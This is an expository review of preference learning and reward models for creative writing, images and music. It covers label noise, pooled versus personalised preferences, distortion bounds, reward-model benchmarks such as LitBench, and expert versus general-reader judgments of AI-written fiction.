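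The labels do not show whether a preference for some surface feature is a bias. Someone who prefers a long answer because it is thorough leaves the same label as someone who is merely impressed by its length. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred, then added four simple measurements: the reply's length, whether it was a refusal, its toxicity and its similarity to the prompt. The models' ability to separate preferred from rejected replies rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These features therefore helped predict what people chose, and perhaps reflected part of what they wanted.

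Random errors can also mislead a reward model when some qualities are harder to judge than others. Suppose readers prefer an original story to a conventional one 80% of the time, and clean prose to prose with mistakes 70% of the time. Originality is hard to recognise in a hurry, so judges get 30% of those verdicts wrong, compared with 2% for mistakes in the prose. Their verdicts would then favour originality about 62% of the time and clean prose about 69% of the time, so a reward model trained on them could learn to value clean prose more than originality, the reverse of what readers prefer.

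| | Originality | Clean prose |
|---|---|---|
| True preference | 80% | 70% |
| Error rate | 30% | 2% |
| Preference in the labels | 62% | 69% |
| True advantage in points | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Advantage that the reward model learns | 0.49 | 0.81 |

Readers would choose an original story with a few mistakes over a clean but conventional one about 63% of the time. The reward model scores the clean one higher, even though every label error rate is well below 50%. Correcting all the labels using the average error rate of 16% doesn't fix this, because the learned advantage is still larger for clean prose (1.28) than for originality (0.74).

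A developer who knew both error rates could correct each kind of pair separately. Having readers judge the same pairs more than once would reveal the higher error rate for originality if they noticed originality on some readings and missed it on others. But if hurried readers miss a subtle quality every time, their verdicts will be consistent, and the labels won't show that they are wrong.

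## Learning one expert's taste or many tastes

When one reader prefers a thriller and another prefers an experimental story, both may be reporting their tastes accurately. If so, a developer who corrects either label as a mistake will train the model on a preference that the reader doesn't have. The developer has to decide whose taste the model should learn, such as the average reader's, one expert's or each user's own.

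### What pooled votes teach a reward model

Most preference training pools everyone's choices and ignores who made them. Suppose two groups of readers would enjoy two stories as follows on a ten-point scale.

| | Thriller | Experimental story |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment among 80% of readers | 7 | 6 |
| Enjoyment among the other 20% | 2 | 9 |
| Average enjoyment | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Share of votes | 80% | 20% |

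If each reader votes for the story she enjoys more, the Bradley-Terry model scores the thriller 1.39 points higher, even though average enjoyment is higher for the experimental story. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, training then multiplies the thriller's odds by about a million. A model that wrote both kinds equally often before training would almost never write the experimental kind afterward.

More votes would not reveal the problem. If the minority had preferred the experimental story only slightly, rating it 7 and the thriller 6, the thriller would have had the higher average, but the votes would have been the same.

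*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the reader's identity. It proves that with plenty of data, and every pair equally likely to be compared, Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others.

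The Borda count can also go against a majority. Suppose 60% of readers rank three stories A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the votes against either rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 70%, so B gets the highest reward even though most readers like A best. Without C in the training data, A would have won. Readers who like A best could also make it win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists all three effects as risks of preference training: minority tastes can disappear, majority tastes can be diluted, and annotators can gain by misreporting.

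Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that an output's Borda count equals its average percentile across readers' individual rankings. A reader who hates a story therefore lowers its score no more than one who merely ranks it last. This hurts a minority with strong feelings, but it isn't always a defect, because it also stops a few people with extreme feelings from deciding the result.

Pooling works well when the disagreement is noise. If readers' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every output, the reward model ranks outputs by average enjoyment. Occasion noise roughly meets this condition, but personal taste often doesn't, because some works please nearly everyone a little while others delight a few people and bore the rest.

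How much satisfaction can pooling lose? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by what the trained model delivers, in the worst case. They measure satisfaction from 0 to 1 and use a parameter b for how closely choices follow it. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

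(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

At b = 1, where people choose the best possible output over the worst 73% of the time, the limit is 1.08. At b = 5, where they do so 99% of the time, it is 2.53, so even the best method might deliver only 39% of the achievable satisfaction. The limit rises as choices become more decisive because they carry less information about how strongly people feel. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a model to win at least half the vote against any rival, reaches this limit. RLHF can do much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in b once the drift penalty is included.

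These are worst cases and may be weak evidence about ordinary training. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analysed RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards and concluded that it achieves decent average satisfaction. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

A policy that raises average satisfaction can still leave some groups worse off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person, learned from these comparisons how often to serve each coffee, and checked the result against the ratings of people left out of training. Compared with serving the four coffees at random, a single policy for everyone raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups.

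| Policy | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| One NLHF policy for everyone | 1.28 |
| Random coffee | 1.12 |
| Policy that depends on the drinker's groups | 1.08 |

The groups were broad, based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. Brodkey and colleagues chose them by judgement after seeing some of the data, so groups chosen without seeing any data might help less.

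### Imitating one expert

A developer can avoid pooling by training a model to judge as one trusted person does. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tried this with nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals, generated from patents, on six dimensions such as technical validity and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues tested how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave exactly the same score as a given expert.

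They compared four methods. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only the proposal and a description of the dimension. Few-shot prompting adds some of the expert's scored examples. Fine-tuning trains the model on the expert's scores. Model editing makes small, targeted changes to the model's weights using a handful of examples and the expert's professional background. For editing, they also tried adding the criteria each expert had described in a questionnaire. The figures are percentages of exact matches.

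| Expert | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuning | Editing | Editing with stated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 42 | 34 | 34 | 36 |
| B | 23 | 44 | 44 | 32 | 29 |
| C | 2 | 11 | 29 | 23 | 21 |
| D | 9 | 30 | 46 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 18 | 23 | 22 | 23 | 19 |
| F | 15 | 23 | 28 | 28 | 27 |
| G | 15 | 19 | 31 | 32 | 18 |
| H | 14 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 31 |
| I | 14 | 22 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
| Average | 16 | 27 | 33 | 29 | 26 |

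Without help, the model matched expert A a third of the time and expert C almost never. Editing beat fine-tuning for five experts, but by less than 5 points each, while fine-tuning beat editing by 26 points for expert D. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing is enough when the model already judges much as the expert does, and that fine-tuning is needed when their judgments differ more.

Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, raised it for one and left it unchanged for one. Also adding the experts' explanations of particular scores lowered average accuracy by another 2 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words. They also note that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so some may have been rationalising their scores.

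The tacit-knowledge explanation fits Spangher and colleagues' finding that written criteria miss much of what people prefer in fiction and humour, but Lin and colleagues' experiment is weak support for it. Their percentages are consistent with tests of only 43 to 148 scores per expert. If the tests were that small, six of the seven declines would be a difference of one to three scores each. They also tested the criteria only with model editing, and the same criteria might have helped in a prompt.

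Exact agreement also depends on how an expert uses the scale, not just on taste. An expert who always scored one point below the model would never match it, even if both ranked the proposals identically. Something like this probably happened with innovativeness, where exact agreement averaged 4%, worse than random guessing on any scale of up to 20 points. Lin and colleagues instead say the hard dimensions are hard because they require outside knowledge and value judgements, but market size, which surely requires outside knowledge, was one of the easier ones at 34%.

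About three months after the first round, the experts scored some of the proposals again. They gave the same score in 37.5% of cases, a score one point higher in 37.5% and one point lower in 25%. Lin and colleagues interpret this as judgement shifting over time. But two rounds aren't enough to distinguish a lasting change of standards from occasion noise, and wine judges vary nearly as much within a day as over a year. It is also unclear how many cases were rescored. The percentages are consistent with as few as eight, in which case the 95% confidence interval for the share of unchanged scores would run from 9% to 76%.

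If the true figure is near 37.5%, the model's results look better. Expert D's fine-tuned model matched 46% of her scores, perhaps as often as she would have matched them herself.

The experiment shows that experts in one field can differ greatly in how hard they are to imitate, and that a developer should test whether an expert's stated rules help before relying on them. It can't show how well current models could learn a novelist's or a sommelier's taste, because it covered only nine experts, one small model and a business task. *PersRM-R1* (2025), which tested reward models on personal writing preferences, found that larger models were consistently more accurate, so results from an 8-billion-parameter model probably understate what is possible now.

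### Predicting a spread of opinion

When a developer doesn't know who gave each verdict, a reward model can at least predict how much people will disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each output a mean score μ and a spread σ in place of a single number:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If a divisive story has a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, and a safe one has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, readers would choose the divisive story 60% of the time. But a developer who wants to please all but the least satisfied 10% of readers would compare the tenth percentiles, −1.6 for the divisive story and −0.1 for the safe one, and choose the safe story.

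The method also yields an r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on chatbot replies that some annotators had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which was which. A similar drop could be a sign that some annotators are rewarding originality and others polish.

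However, the same wide spread can arise when half the readers love a story and half hate it, or when all of them are unsure what they think. The formula also draws the two scores independently, so it can't represent cases where the readers who love one story are the ones who hate the other.

A distributional model can discard the disagreement it seems designed to capture. Zhai and colleagues describe their video reward model as predicting a distribution of human preference, but their rescoring of disputed videos had already removed most of the disagreement, and the target for each video was a single score on each quality dimension.

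### Predicting one person's choices

If the developer does know who chose what, the reward model can take the user into account. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, do this for images in three steps:

1. A vision model labels 50,000 images for about 500 visual attributes, such as style, palette and mood, and a neural network compresses these into 50 dimensions.
2. A second network learns to score any image on the 50 dimensions.
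3. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of those scores. Her weights are a set shared by all users plus her own deviations, which the Bradley-Terry model estimates from her past choices.

Training penalises large deviations from the shared weights, so the weights for a user with few recorded choices stay close to the shared ones. This amounts to assuming that a new user has typical taste until their choices show otherwise.

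In a test on 631 real users, the method predicted about 77% of the 50 choices held back from each person, between 5.5 and 7.9 points more than shared weights alone. The advantage appeared even among users with 11 to 20 training choices. Some of this advantage might not carry over to new subjects if a user's training and test pairs came from the same requests.

Bai and colleagues then used the personal rewards to steer an image generator. A language model judged the results, and the users themselves never saw them. The model built a profile of each user from their recorded choices and used it to compare the steered images with ordinary ones, preferring the steered images in 63% of comparisons. Four general measures of image quality showed no consistent gain, which suggests that the images had become more personal and not simply better.

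In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,000 generated images, with 15 raters for each image. When a new user rates 15 images, the paper's model finds the five known raters with the most similar tastes and blends their profiles. It then predicted which of two images the new user rated higher with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for the best generic reward model.

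Most of that accuracy comes from shared taste. On pairs that people disagreed about, a model that predicts only from average taste can do no better than 50%. Maerten and colleagues' model reached 55% on these pairs for new users and 61% for known raters, who had each supplied about 320 training ratings. Overall accuracy rose to almost 80% when they excluded pairs with nearly equal ratings, so many of the errors were on choices that the users themselves might have made differently another time.

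They also had six raters compare images optimised for their own taste, images optimised for another rater's taste, and the original images. The raters slightly preferred images optimised for their own taste. The scores imply that a person would choose such an image over one optimised for somebody else about 54% of the time, and over the original about 57% of the time.

| Study | Examples per person | Result |
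|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, business proposals | 6 edits | Exact matches rose from 16% to 25% |
| Bai and colleagues, images | 11 to 20 choices, or more | 5.5 to 7.9 points above shared weights |
| Maerten and colleagues, new users | 15 ratings | 55% on disputed pairs |
| Maerten and colleagues, known raters | About 320 ratings | 61% on disputed pairs |

It matters which examples a person judges, as well as how many. In Lin and colleagues' study, a single edit raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 8 points, depending on the proposal, and edits after the sixth brought no consistent gain.

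In creative writing, *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) fitted a separate model to each of 101 readers, using five datasets with 1,471 stories. Each model used 17 measurements, such as sentence length, variety of topics and changes of emotion, to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer. In one dataset, seven critics and writers judged only about 21 stories each. That gives roughly 200 pairs per person, but far less independent information than 200 separate choices would.

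The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and sentence structure, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and emotional range. A developer might therefore capture part of a reader's taste by asking which group she belongs to. But the experts and the lay readers judged different stories on different scales, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the material.

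Other systems try to write down a reader's criteria by inferring them from her choices. *PREFINE* (2025) gives a language model pairs of story plots with the reader's past choices, and asks it for three to five criteria that she probably applies to each aspect of a story. *P-GenRM* (2026) similarly infers criteria from a user's chosen and rejected answers, and *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) does so for images, without retraining the model for each user. This approach doesn't rely on what people say about their own taste, which may be why it is popular. But the inferred criteria are guesses, and the model can write plausible ones even when the choices were mostly noise.

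Outsiders are poor judges of whether personalisation has worked. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to rate personalised answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and even trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The paper argues that ideally the person who receives the answer should judge it.

### Offering a choice of styles

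A developer can also let users choose instead of predicting what they will like. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes models that present a range of reasonable answers and models that users can steer towards particular attributes. If a model offers both the thriller and the experimental story, and each reader picks her favourite, average enjoyment is 7.4, compared with 6.6 when everyone gets the experimental story. If readers pick the wrong one 10% of the time, the average is still about 7.2.

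Letting a user choose among several options requires no history, so it works for a first-time user, and each choice adds to what the developer knows about her. Choosing takes little effort with four images and a lot with four novels. The options also have to differ in ways that matter to people, and *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) gives a rule for deciding when they can. Two short stories with distinct tones leave room for personal preference, whereas a sum or a translation does not.

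### When personal taste can be learned

Personalising can help only if a judge's reliability exceeds the consensus between judges, because the gap between them is her personal taste. The size of the gap also limits the benefit. A perfect generic model would know shared taste exactly, and its scores would correlate with one judge's at the square root of the consensus. A perfect personal model would know all her stable opinions and correlate at the square root of her reliability. If ratings follow bell curves, a correlation of ρ means predicting her choice between two random items with this accuracy:

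accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

| What people judged | Reliability | Consensus | Best generic model | Best personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, from Ashton's averages | 0.50 | 0.34 | 70% | 75% |
| Wine, from the study that measured both | 0.73 | 0.41 | 72% | 83% |
| Abstract art, from Leder and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.19 | 64% | 83% |

For wine judges like Ashton's, perfect knowledge of a person's taste would add only 5 points, and a real system would gain less. For abstract art, it could add about 18 points. In every row, occasion noise keeps even a perfect personal model well below 100%. Before collecting a history from every user, a developer should estimate both figures, which only requires a few dozen people to rate the same items twice.

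Noise also means each person has to give more examples. If a reader prefers one of two styles and chooses it 80% of the time, a developer who goes by the majority of five choices will identify her preference 94% of the time. If she chooses it only 60% of the time, the majority of five choices will be right 68% of the time, and the majority of fifteen will be right 79% of the time. These figures are for learning a single either-or preference, whereas Bai and colleagues estimate 50 weights per user.

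A wrong guess about someone's taste can be worse than no guess. In the thriller example, a developer who sorts readers into the two groups has to be right more than 64% of the time to do better than giving everyone the experimental story. When the developer has only a few noisy choices from each person, it may be better to use broad groups or offer several styles until there is enough evidence to personalise.

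## What preference training has achieved in writing, images and music

Training a model on people's tastes can succeed in one respect and fail in another. The reward model may predict judgments outside its training data, yet people may not prefer the work of a model trained with it. Even if they do, experts may disagree with the public. The predictions are the easiest part to test, because a developer can check them against existing judgments without asking anyone to evaluate new work.

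### Predicting which story readers prefer

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench* from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. They paired stories and counted the one with more votes as the winner. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the newer story won. They also dropped pairs with similar vote counts, and removed others until the longer story won about half the time. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

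The best reward models predicted 78% of the test pairs correctly. The best general-purpose language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73% without training on the votes. Careful filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting times levelled off at 65%. A vote count pools many readers' judgments, so it should contain less occasion noise than one annotator's choice and be easier to predict. But it may also reflect things other than enjoyment, such as how many people saw the story.

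*StoryAlign* tests whether a model can pick the best of four stories, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best existing model was right 66% of the time, and the paper's own reward model 75%. For most of the labels, four language models voted and people then checked the result, so a model could do well partly by matching those four models' preferences.

Existing reward models did much worse when the winning story was by a person and the others were by machines. The new reward model did better, but about 30,000 of its 100,000 training pairs compared a human story with a deliberately damaged rewrite, so it may simply have learned to recognise human writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because when reward models chose among 16 stories by the same language model, people ranked the new reward model's choice below a rival's in fewer than 30% of cases.

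In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on pairs of texts in which neither had an obvious fault. Their WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,800 pairs of texts in English or Chinese, from poems to advertisements. They first removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest for creative quality, and a pair qualified only if at least two of three agreed on which text was better.

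Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, barely better than guessing. Such models can reach 95% on tests that reward spotting errors, which suggests they had learned much more about faults than about creative quality. The 52.7% average is slightly too low, however. One of the four models was built for mathematics, and its English results are almost identical to another model's, probably because of a copying error. Without the mathematics model and the duplicated results, the average is about 55%.

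Three other reward models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. One scored 81.8% in English, the result Ying and colleagues emphasise, and 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone can't explain the high score. In Fein and colleagues' study, training a reward model to reason first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

| Test | Guessing | Best general-purpose model | Best reward model |
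|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench, two stories | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| *StoryAlign*, four stories | 25% | 66% | 75% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, two English texts | 50% | 69% | 82% |

Differences in length may also partly explain the result in the last row. Ying and colleagues describe their pairs as matched for length, but the standard deviation of length is three times as large for the preferred English texts as for the rejected ones. The two texts in some pairs must therefore differ noticeably in length.

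Reported accuracy also varies widely between genres, with one model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry. The percentages for that genre are consistent with a test of only 11 pairs, in which the model got two right. If so, the 95% confidence interval would run from 2% to 52%, and the model may have done little worse than guessing.

### From choosing stories to writing them

A reward model that predicts votes on human-written stories may be much less useful for judging machine-written ones. Fein and colleagues had two language models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to select the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. When 46 crowd workers compared the two, they chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time.

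That is a small difference for the two extremes of 64 stories. If scores follow bell curves, the reward model would correctly predict a crowd worker's choice between two random machine-written stories only about 52% of the time. Noise in the workers' choices must account for part of the drop from 78%. The stories may also have been more alike than those on Reddit, and the reward model had learned only from human-written stories.

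This experiment tested selection, and no model learned to write better from it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, did train a writer, a small language model with 4 billion parameters. They relied on the idea that it is easier to recognise a good story than to write one. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories on a criterion such as plot or character.
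3. Each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and training makes the more successful stories more likely.
4. After every 100 training steps, the researchers add a criterion. The newest one gets half of the weight, and the older ones share the rest.

Three professional annotators then compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and untrained models, in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and it also did better on each of the more specific criteria. All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, so two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average, compared with about 61% for Ashton's wine judges.

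This is good evidence that training can produce stories that professionals prefer, at least when the starting model is weak. But it isn't evidence that a model can learn from unreliable human judges, because people supplied only the criteria for the reward and the model did the judging. Motwani and colleagues also did not ask ordinary readers, whose preferences might have differed.

Other reinforcement learning studies are harder to interpret. In *Writer-R1* (2026), four experts scored texts without knowing which model had written them. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.741, compared with 0.684 for a model four times its size. The experts used the same criteria and scale as the benchmark's automated judges, so their scores measure how well the texts met those criteria. The experts might have chosen differently if asked which text they would rather read.

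*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) trained models to retell stories, but its annotators still rated the human versions higher for overall quality and for how well they worked as narratives. The annotators did not agree closely. The average correlation between each annotator's ratings and the median of the other two was only 0.24 for whether a story was logical, and 0.48 for how well it worked as a narrative.

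### Models trained on an author's books

The best evidence on how experts and the public compare comes from a study of a model trained on books instead of ratings. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what to write about, then wrote up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

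The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They divided the books into short passages, had a language model summarise each one, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce the passage from its summary. They left the passages that the writers had to imitate out of the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make the preferences sound stronger than they were. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt 70% of the time, those odds are 2.33 and 0.43, and the ratio is 5.4. The table shows percentages calculated from these ratios.

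| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, but on quality they chose the AI excerpt only modestly more often than the human one (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63%). General readers had already preferred the prompted models' writing, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, describe the same experiment with 131 lay readers, so their figures are not an independent replication. They count the majority verdict on each pair. By that count, experts preferred the human excerpt in 83% of pairs with prompted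 models and the AI excerpt in 62% of pairs with fine-tuned ones.

The fine-tuned model had an important advantage because it had learned from everything an author had published, while the writers worked from 20 passages and whatever else they remembered. The task also tested imitation rather than writing in one's own voice, and 450 words are too few to show whether a writer can sustain a plot. The researchers compared each fine-tuned excerpt with three human excerpts, so each question covered only 30 fine-tuned excerpts. But GPT-4o is now an old model, so the results may well understate what current models can do.

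The public's preference for AI writing may be weaker outside the laboratory. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

### What experts and general readers look for

The MFA readers agreed with one another much more than wine judges usually do. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

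| Kappa between readers | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, prompted models | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.26 |

A kappa of 0.67 implies that two experts chose the same excerpt about 84% of the time. The experts therefore mostly agreed on the better excerpt in each pair. The overall preference for the fine-tuned model was 58% because they chose the AI excerpt in slightly more pairs than the human one, not because they chose almost at random.

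General readers often disagreed with one another, but their average preference is still meaningful. About 20 of them judged each pair, and their overall preference for the fine-tuned model was too strong to be chance. But if a developer collects only one verdict per pair, an MFA reader's verdict would be a much better guide to what other MFA readers like than a general reader's would be to what other general readers like.

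The two groups also gave different reasons. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Experts wrote longer explanations and discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and how particular phrases created an effect. They often praised or criticised the same detail in an excerpt.

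Shared training may account for some of this agreement. The experts all came from American writing programmes and were mostly between 25 and 35, so they could have learned the same conventions. The comparisons may also have led them to favour excerpts that were easy to read. One writer, after learning that they had preferred AI excerpts, admitted looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about passing over something more original.

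### Learning from works and learning from ratings

The prompted models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment had gone through their developers' preference training. Experts disliked the models' writing, while general readers slightly preferred it to the MFA writers'. We would expect this if the annotators used in that training had tastes closer to general readers' than to experts'. However, the experiment doesn't show that preference training caused the difference.

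Training on books then succeeded where prompting hadn't, even with experts. One possible reason is that each example carries more information. A verdict on a preference pair carries at most one bit, or at most 0.28 bits if it has a 20% chance of being reversed. A passage from a novel contains hundreds of choices of word and rhythm, all made by someone the developer already considers a good writer.

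Books also limit the harm an unreliable judge can do. Someone still has to choose the authors, but that choice can rest on decades of reviews and prizes, much as Hume's standard rests on works that have pleased readers over a long period, so an annotator's mood hardly matters. But biases that many critics share will still affect the choice.

*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a smaller study with similar results, describes a scriptwriting system that learns reusable writing skills from novels. Five readers compared its scripts with those the same system wrote without the skills, and preferred the trained version in 49 of 75 judgements. A professional screenwriter also preferred the trained system's script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. However, two of the five readers co-wrote the paper, and the screenwriter's result could easily have arisen by chance.

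None of these experiments trained one model on books and an otherwise identical one on ratings, so they don't prove that books are the better source. Which source is better would also depend on the goal. Fine-tuning on Han Kang's novels is an obvious way to imitate her, but it gives a model little guidance on which of two unfamiliar styles readers would enjoy more. Developers can combine the two sources. For about 10,000 of its training pairs, *StoryAlign* had one language model continue a story with access to the human author's continuation and another continue it without that access. It then labeled the first model's version as the preferred one.

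### Images and music

Generic reward models for images are often wrong about individual choices. Their accuracy was 61% in Zhu and colleagues' study and 64% in Maerten and colleagues'. Training on their rewards can still improve an image generator, because random errors partly cancel out over many images.

Xu and colleagues describe this process from annotation to the finished model. They collected absolute scores for general image quality and separate annotations on the attractiveness of faces and the realism of skin and hair. They then fine-tuned reward models to judge how well an image matched its prompt, how good it looked and, for portraits, how convincing the person was.

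During training, the generator makes a group of images for each prompt. In the standard version of the algorithm, an image's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the best has an advantage of 1.41 and the worst −1.41, so training makes images like the best one more likely.

This is a problem when all the images are good. Scores of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 produce the same advantages as scores with the same pattern but a wider spread, although a difference of 0.1 may be only error in the reward model. Xu and colleagues therefore filtered their training prompts by how widely the rewards varied within a group.

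Researchers trained one model to generate images and another to edit them, then combined the two. In public-style arenas, where models compete head to head, the final model's Elo rating was 78 points higher than the original's for generating images and 93 points higher for editing. By the usual Elo formula, it would beat the original about 61% of the time at generating and 63% at editing. These ratings do not separate experts from other judges, so they cannot show whether professional photographers or designers would also prefer the final model.

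*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of reward model matters in inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of an image. For each task, a generator produced 16 versions and a reward model scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions became a preference pair for DPO. The researchers repeated this with nine reward models and two generators.

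The reward model HPSv2 gave higher scores to bright, detailed and vividly coloured images, while PickScore had the opposite bias. PickScore helped the generator that already made vivid images, and HPSv2 helped the one that made plain images. A reward model can apparently be useful because its bias offsets the generator's, so its success with one generator is a poor reason to trust it with another.

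Ranking the images by their average position across all nine reward models gave more dependable results. On one benchmark, the average score GPT-4 gave the first generator rose from 79.4 to 82.2 with the combined ranking, but did not rise with random pairs. Shen and colleagues report that their final models also did better in human evaluations. As with a panel of wine judges, averaging would not remove a bias shared by all nine reward models.

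None of these experiments tested music, and their results may not carry over if listeners disagree as much about songs as they did about singers in the work Bruder and colleagues describe. If two listeners' ratings of songs correlated at 0.2, they would prefer the same song from a random pair only 56% of the time. A developer would then need many listeners to establish that training had improved the songs. Hearing two full songs also takes several minutes, and judging short clips would miss how a song develops. A convincing study would need to report the reward model's accuracy on new verdicts, a blind comparison of songs from before and after training, and separate results for musicians and other listeners.

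### Removing faults or improving good work

If preference training mainly removes faults, it should help less as models improve and make fewer of them. The results so far are mixed. Motwani and colleagues' training made a weak model write much better, but it still lost most comparisons with larger untrained models from the same family. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, its win rate rose from 12% to 40% against a model twice its size, and from 2% to 28% against one more than three times its size.

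Yet the method helped larger models more. When the researchers trained models of different sizes and compared each with its original version, the trained model's win rate rose from 55% for the smallest to 75% for the largest. The largest had only 14 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the best current models.

Reward models can learn to recognize merits as well as faults if their training data contain both. In *StoryAlign*, training raised one model's accuracy from 60% to 74% on stories that differed mainly in fluency, and from 53% to 79% on those that differed mainly in creativity. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke. The losers were often dry or confusing, but grammatical errors usually didn't distinguish them from the winners.

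Direct evidence shows that removing faults helped the fine-tuned imitations. An AI detector recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI writing, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among MFA readers, prompted excerpts that the detector rated as more AI-like were less popular, and fine-tuning greatly weakened that relationship. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the change to clichés, but the density of clichés accounted for only 16% of the link between detector scores and preference, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25%. The rest could be subtler faults, or strengths that the researchers did not measure.

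Judges also do not always agree about faults and disagree about excellence. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects results from studies of writing, including one in which experts decided whether stories passed tests of craft.

| Quality of the story | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|
| Theme | 0.66 |
| Voice | 0.44 |
| Originality | about 0.40 |
| Structure | 0.39 |
| Pacing | 0.39 |
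| Coherence | 0.27 |

Experts agreed less about incoherence than about originality. Kappa also depends on how many stories pass each test, so small differences in the table may mean little. Still, a developer can't assume that labels will be reliable just because they concern something that sounds like a plain fault, such as incoherence.

A developer could test this by having editors correct the obvious faults in both models' stories before other experts compare them. If the trained model's advantage disappears, training mostly taught it to avoid mistakes that an editor could fix.

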